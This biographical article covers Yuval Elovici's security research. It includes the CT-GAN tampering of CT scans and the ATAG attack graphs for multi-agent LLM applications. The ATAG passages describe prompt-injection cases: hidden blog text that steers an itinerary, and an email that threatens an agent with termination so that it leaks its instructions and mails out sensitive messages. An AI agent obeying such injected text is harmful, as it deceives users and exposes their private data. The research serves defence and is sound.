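In September 2014, five months after he took charge of the Cyber Security Research Center, Elovici became research director of iTrust, a cybersecurity centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). The university had founded iTrust in 2012 with a grant from Singapore's defence ministry. The centre mainly studied the security of computer-controlled physical systems, such as water plants and power grids. According to iTrust (2015), Elovici led its research on the Internet of Things while keeping his posts at BGU. Aditya Mathur was the centre's overall director.

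Elovici's main project was a laboratory for testing connected devices. Some malware acts only in a particular place or situation, so an infected smartwatch might pass an ordinary inspection but become harmful when its owner enters a certain office. Researchers at the laboratory could simulate changes in location, movement and light while monitoring the device. iTrust (2016) reported that the laboratory was operating by mid-2016, with Shabtai as a collaborator and the BGU doctoral student Shachar Siboni on the team. That October, attackers used hijacked baby monitors, printers and cameras to make major websites unreachable, an attack that OpenGov Asia described in its article on the laboratory.

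The team also developed a scanner that recognises device types from patterns in their wireless traffic, even when it is encrypted. A network owner can use it to find a forgotten camera, but a stranger could also use it to learn what equipment is in someone's home. Other iTrust researchers demonstrated this danger by sorting 22 devices into ten classes from 76 hours of traffic. In 2017, Elovici began a one-year project with Custodio Technologies to identify devices on customers' premises while preserving privacy. The project aimed to detect malicious traffic between the devices and the telecommunications network (iTrust, 2017).

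His second Singapore post came with a much larger budget. On May 13, 2016, SUTD and the defence and technology company ST Electronics launched a joint cybersecurity laboratory worth S$44.3 million (about US$32 million at the time), with support from Singapore's National Research Foundation. That was almost four times the value of the agreement that created BGU's research centre. Some 60 researchers were to work on security data analysis, trusted monitoring, and detecting employees who were malicious or had been deceived by an attacker. iTrust announced that Elovici would direct the laboratory, and his Cyber@BGU biography lists him as its SUTD principal investigator.

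The end dates are less clear. iTrust (2018), a newsletter for January to March, still listed Elovici as research director, but the contact lists in iTrust (2019), from the middle of that year, and iTrust (2020) omit him. He therefore probably left the iTrust post between early 2018 and mid-2019. A speaker biography for a 2019 congress in Moscow still gives both Singapore posts, but speakers often reuse old biographies. No comparable evidence shows when his role in the ST Electronics laboratory ended. By October 2024, his biography from Americans for Ben-Gurion University included neither post. iTrust (2026) lists Jianying Zhou as the centre's director and does not include Elovici among its managers.

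Some of the work continued after his appointment ended. In February 2019, the National Research Foundation awarded iTrust S$4 million over five years to maintain four test facilities, including the one for connected devices. Elovici was still publishing with SUTD collaborators in 2022, although journal articles can appear years after the research is done.

### Morphisec

Elovici has also worked with security companies in Israel. He headed the scientific and technological committee of the Cabarnit Consortium, which brought together seven companies and ten academic groups. The trade ministry financed its annual budget of about $7 million. In 2014, the year he took the iTrust post, he co-founded Morphisec, which The Conversation describes as a BGU spin-off.

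Morphisec sells moving target defence, which makes a computer harder to attack by changing details that attackers rely on. Many attacks take over a legitimate program by using code or data at a known place in its memory. If the defence moves that code each time the program starts, an attack built for the old location fails. Morphisec's software also leaves a decoy at the old location. Legitimate code receives the new location, so anything that tries to use the decoy is probably hostile.

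This approach avoids much of the difficulty with rare malware, because the software does not have to judge every file. But an attacker who can discover the new locations regains the advantage, and moving code around does not stop a criminal who logs in with a stolen password.

Morphisec raised $31 million in March 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Morphisec reels in $31M funding round* (2021). It was then selling midsized firms security products for servers and employees' devices, promising that they would not need a large security team. In 2026, the company announced that the research firm Gartner had named it a representative vendor of automated moving target defence for the fourth year running, in a statement carried by CIO Influence as *Morphisec Recognized for Fourth Consecutive Year in Gartner® Hype Cycle™* (2026). The listing confirms that Morphisec sells this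 kind of product but does not measure how well it works.

An undated entry on The Org lists Elovici as founder and board member of Morphisec from 2014. His October 2024 biography still calls him the company's co-founder, but this does not show whether he remains on the board or owns shares.

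## How AI security joined the group's research

Elovici's group first used machine learning for defence. Its malware classifiers and the Kitsune intrusion detection system learned from data to recognise attacks. But an attacker who works out what such a program responds to can design an attack that it misses. The group went on to study how attackers use AI and how AI systems can be attacked, and later the security of language models and the agents that companies build with them.

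AI security means protecting AI systems from people who try to deceive, steal from or misuse them. An attacker can deceive a machine-learning model with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight, add up the results and report a weapon if the total is above zero. If the weights average 0.05 in size and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5. A picture that scored 4 now scores −1, so the classifier no longer reports a weapon, although no single pixel has changed much. Modern neural networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

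*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis et al., 2023), a survey that Elovici co-wrote, defines offensive AI broadly as "the use or abuse of AI to accomplish a malicious task". "Use" covers acts such as cloning a manager's voice to commit a crime, and "abuse" covers attacks on AI systems themselves, including adversarial examples.

### AI as a tool for attackers

Elovici spoke about the first of these dangers at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, on January 23, 2018. His talk, "Enhancing offensive capacity by creating attack toolboxes", covered how attackers could use AI to identify targets and make their attacks cheaper and more scalable, according to the summary in Ben-Gurion University's *Cyber@BGU Presenting at World Economic Forum Annual Meeting*.

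In a Jerusalem Post report that BGU republished as *Artificial Intelligence Cyber-hacking Arms Race At Full Throttle*, Elovici described how an attacker could evade the kind of detector his own group had built. The attacker tests malicious code in a laboratory against every possible detection engine, and an AI program automatically rewrites the code until existing tools no longer detect it. The method works best when the attacker can obtain a copy of the detector, which is easier with a commercial antivirus program than with a system trained on one company's private traffic.

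A year later, Elovici, Mirsky, Mahler and Ilan Shelef showed in *CT-GAN* (2019) that AI could also falsify medical evidence. They altered three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs to add or remove signs of cancer. Shelef worked at Soroka University Medical Center in Beer-Sheva.

Their software used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one producing fake images while the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The team trained two GANs to fill in a missing part of a scan, one on samples with cancer and the other on healthy samples. To alter a patient's scan, the software cuts out a small box of tissue, fills the gap using the appropriate GAN, and pastes the result back with added noise to hide the join. It works on a small box because a CT scan can have more than 157 million pixels, while the best GANs of the time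 could handle about two million.

The researchers hired three radiologists to diagnose 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. The radiologists diagnosed malignant cancer in 99 per cent of the patients whose scans had false tumours, and called 94 per cent of those with removed tumours healthy. Even after being told about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the first group and 87 per cent of the second. Removal was probably harder to detect because it left no suspicious object to examine. An AI screening model misdiagnosed every altered case.

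To test whether an attacker could reach the scans, the team also covertly connected a device to a CT scanner's line on an active hospital network, then intercepted and changed its images. This makes the threat more credible than the radiologists' errors alone would. However, three radiologists are a small sample, and a real patient would often have further tests before treatment. Mirsky and colleagues replied that an attacker might succeed even if the patient was never treated, since a false finding and months of follow-up scans could make a political candidate withdraw.

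Other researchers turned to detecting altered scans. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares methods for doing this and uses the CT-GAN results as evidence that hospitals need them. A detector trained on one generator's fakes may miss those of a newer generator. Digital signatures avoid this problem because if the scanner signs each image, the hospital can detect any later change, however realistic it looks. The CT-GAN results show what was possible in 2019. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so an attacker today would have better tools.

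### What security experts feared in 2022

The survey of offensive AI, which its eleven authors completed in November 2022, covered many more kinds of attack. They searched the literature for ways in which AI could help someone attack an organisation and found 32, from guessing passwords to hiding malware. They then asked 35 specialists, 16 from universities and 19 from industry and government, to rate each one from 1 to 7 on four aspects:

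- **Profit (*P*)** is the benefit to the attacker of using AI instead of other methods.
- **Achievability (*A*)** is how easily the attacker could build and use the AI tool.
- **Defeatability (*D*)** is how easily a defender could detect or prevent the attack.
- **Harm (*H*)** is the damage the attack could do.

After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the researchers calculated a threat score, *T* = *H* × ½(*P* + *A*) / *D*, and treated any score above 1 as a significant threat. A hypothetical attack with *P* = 0.8, *A* = 0.6, *H* = 0.7 and *D* = 0.4 scores about 1.2. If a better defence raises *D* to 0.7, the score falls to 0.7. At *D* = 0.1, the same attack would score 4.9. Because the formula divides by *D*, the score is very sensitive to small changes in *D* when a defence is weak. Small differences in opinion about the hardest attacks to stop could therefore change the ranking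 substantially.

Nineteen of the 32 capabilities scored above 1. Respondents from universities and industry both ranked impersonation first. For example, a criminal could pose as an employee using a deepfake, which is a realistic synthetic voice or video. They differed on much of the rest. Academics ranked fooling fingerprint or face recognition second, but it did not make industry's top ten. Industry respondents worried more about AI that finds weaknesses in software or reconstructs how a program works. Evading intrusion detection, which resembles Elovici's example at Davos, ranked twelfth overall. Mirsky and colleagues suggested that attackers would struggle to plan how to evade detection on a network they had not seen.

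The panel was small, and the researchers acknowledged that specialists in both AI and security were hard to recruit. The ratings reflect informed opinion in 2022 and do not measure actual attacks.

Their forecast became outdated sooner than their ranking. They expected AI to help attackers mainly at the start of an attack, when they gather information and gain entry, and at the end, when they do damage. They thought botnets that could find their own way through an organisation's varied systems were unlikely in the near future, because AI could not yet learn new tasks effectively on its own. By July 2025, researchers had built language-model prototypes that covered some of the steps in between. These included gaining higher access rights on a computer and moving from one machine to another, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, a review from that month.

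The 2022 forecast held for less than three years. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic described what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites that report and a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026. In the assessment, the most capable closed models, which are not available for download, achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks. This was the most severe outcome the tests measured, and it means that an attacker can run any program on the target.

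### Sponsors and AI as a target

Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, gave BGU a dedicated centre for its work on AI security, the Fujitsu Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in Israel. The centre probably opened between spring 2021 and spring 2022, because Ben-Gurion University's undated announcement gives Fujitsu's revenue for the financial year that ended in March 2021. The contract was for three years. Both partners would develop and evaluate security technologies, and Fujitsu would also choose scenarios for testing them.

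An early project was on out-of-distribution detection, which recognises data unlike the data used to train a model. An ordinary classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on, so one trained on cars and lorries may label a drone a car with high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector can instead flag the drone as unfamiliar. The partners planned to use the method to detect attacks on drones, fraud in network communications and faulty products. It is similar to Kitsune's method and can cause the same kind of false alarm. The announcement also gave the example of an attacker who adds noise to video so that an AI system misidentifies people.

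Elovici said the partners could "make systems that are based on AI more robust to attacks". He meant protecting the AI component itself, rather than using AI to protect a network.

Fujitsu and BGU later developed a vulnerability scanner and guardrails for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such a scanner sends a model many known attacks and records which ones succeed. Guardrails are filters meant to block dangerous requests or answers while the model is in use. The number of attacks in a scanner's library measures how broad its tests are, but not how well the guardrails would stop an unrecorded attack.

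Deutsche Telekom, the group's older sponsor, had a similar interest in mobile networks. It helped found the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to develop an open version of the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator. In a traditional network, equipment works only with other equipment from the same vendor. The open design lets operators combine vendors' products and use machine learning to manage them, for example to decide which cell should serve each phone.

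In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022), Habler, Bitton and colleagues examined how attackers could exploit the machine-learning models used in these networks. Elovici, Shabtai, Mimran and Brodt worked on the study with Heiko Lehmann of Telekom's T-Labs. The team classified attackers by which parts of the system they could reach and what they knew about the model. An attacker who can only query a model has fewer options than one who can change its training data. The researchers also demonstrated an attack on the model that assigns phones to cells, and built a tool that operators can use to assess the risks of a particular use.

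Defence is difficult because some tasks in the network allow no more than ten milliseconds for a decision. People can't check each decision in that time, and even an automatic check may take too long. The study therefore compared defences by the running time and memory they require as well as by the attacks they address. Its main limitation was that the network design was still immature in 2022, so the researchers had to rely partly on planning documents. IUCC dates the journal version to April 2025, more than three years after the first version.

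### Attack graphs for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by searching the web or sending email. Companies can link several agents into one application and give each a different task. An attacker who deceives one agent may then influence the next, so testing each model alone can miss the most serious danger. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem with a method that security teams already used for office networks. The seven researchers, all at BGU, included Elovici, Shabtai and Puzis.

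ATAG produces an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal by combining weaknesses. It extends MulVAL, an open-source program that uses logic to derive such graphs. Elovici, Shabtai and others had already adapted MulVAL to containers, the sealed packages in which companies run much of their cloud software.

The user first describes the application as a list of facts, such as that one agent receives the user's request, that it passes its output to a second agent, or that the second agent can reach the internet. The list also includes which language model each agent uses, which attacks work against that model and which guardrails are missing. The researchers then supply rules of the form "if all these conditions are true, the attacker can achieve this result". MulVAL applies the rules to the facts and adds every result to the list. A new result can satisfy a condition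 in another rule, so the program continues until nothing more follows, and the chain of results is the attack graph.

The first test application was a trip planner with three agents. The table sets out the rules that produced its graph.

| Agent | Conditions | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| City selection | Receives the user's request; its model accepts malicious links; no filter checks the input | Prompt injection: the agent obeys instructions hidden in its input |
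| Travel research | Receives output from the deceived agent; its model can be led to malicious sites; it has internet access | Excessive agency: the agent goes beyond its intended task |
| Itinerary | Receives output from the travel research agent; its model accepts malicious content; it writes the final answer | Misinformation: the user receives a false itinerary |

In the attack, a user asks for a five-day cultural trip to Palermo, and the attacker adds an instruction to prioritize a certain travel blog. The research agent opens the blog, which contains invisible text praising a bar at a location the attacker has chosen. The last agent adds the bar to the itinerary, sending the traveller there. The scenario assumes that the attacker can already alter the user's request, which may be the hardest step in practice.

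Each rule requires all its conditions, so the graph also shows where a defence would help. If the developer adds an input filter to the first agent, the first result no longer follows, and neither do the other two, which depend on it. However, the rules treat the filter as either present or absent, whereas a real filter stops some malicious instructions and misses others.

The second application answered email automatically. An orchestrator assigned work to four other agents, which fetched messages, sorted them, ranked their urgency and drafted replies. The attacker first sent an email that threatened the sorting agent with termination and told it to include its instructions in its output. The drafting agent then sent those instructions to the attacker, who used them to write a second email. This one asked for a list of recent messages marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential", including the first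 50 characters of each. The drafting agent searched the mailbox and sent the list. It had permission to do both, so checking permissions alone would not have stopped the theft.

ATAG takes its facts about model weaknesses from a database that the researchers built for it. Each record lists an attack, the exact model version it works against, its effect, its severity and, where known, its success rate. One record, for example, covers an attack that planted a malicious file among the documents Llama 3 8B used, with a 64 per cent success rate. The 2025 database had only 44 records for 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the team's own attacks. ATAG can't derive an attack from a weakness that nobody has entered, so a new model with no records would look safe.

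The program also ranks attack paths by multiplying the risk scores along each path. In a simplified example, a path with three steps that succeed 80, 50 and 64 per cent of the time scores about 0.26. This works if each rate stays the same after the earlier steps succeed. That is doubtful here, because every agent in both applications used the same model, GPT-4o mini. If the model follows one malicious instruction, it may be more likely to follow the next, and the true risk would be higher than the score. For single agents, ATAG estimates potential impact by counting connections to other agents, so a text-formatting agent with many connections could rank above an agent with few connections that can make payments.

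Gandhi and colleagues reported that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. But they had written the rules for those same attacks, so the result shows that the method can represent known attacks and gives little evidence of whether it can discover new ones. They left its performance on larger applications and the automatic choice of defences to later work. For now, ATAG seems most useful as a planning tool for developers who know their application well and want to see how one weakness could lead to another.

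The version of *ATAG* published on June 4, 2026 added a third test application (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026). Elovici has also continued to work on adversarial examples. In January 2026, Ben-Gurion University (2026) listed press coverage of *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, a paper it linked to Elovici, Nassi, Shabtai and Jacob Shams. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because a pattern that works on a screen may fail once light, distance and camera angle change how it looks.

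### Elovici's stated views on AI risk

In public, Elovici has mostly discussed AI as a tool that attackers use or a system they try to subvert. At Davos in 2018, he also said that AI could speed up theft after a break-in, referring to ordinary espionage and crime. An intruder may find too much data to search by hand, and an AI program could scan the machine and decide which documents to steal first. The email attack in the ATAG study later used an AI agent for a similar search.

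His colleagues spoke about other subjects at Davos, Shapira about defenders' use of AI and Rokach about the arms race between attackers and defenders, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU Cyber Security Experts at Davos (with video)* (2018). Shapira told the Jerusalem Post that attackers "are winning", because a defender must find every hole and an attacker needs only one. She added that defences can still work by making an attack cost more than it earns.

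Rokach has since joined a United Nations panel on AI. In *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*, he told the news agency JNS that he would stress AI safety there, and JNS described his aim as keeping the technology "from going off the rails". Elovici expressed a narrower concern at Davos and in the Fujitsu announcement, and did not discuss human extinction or the loss of human control over AI in either. When agents exceed their intended tasks in the ATAG study, it is because a human attacker has deceived them. Elovici's Ben-Gurion University profile lists both the use of AI to detect threats and the security of "next-gen AI systems" among his research interests.
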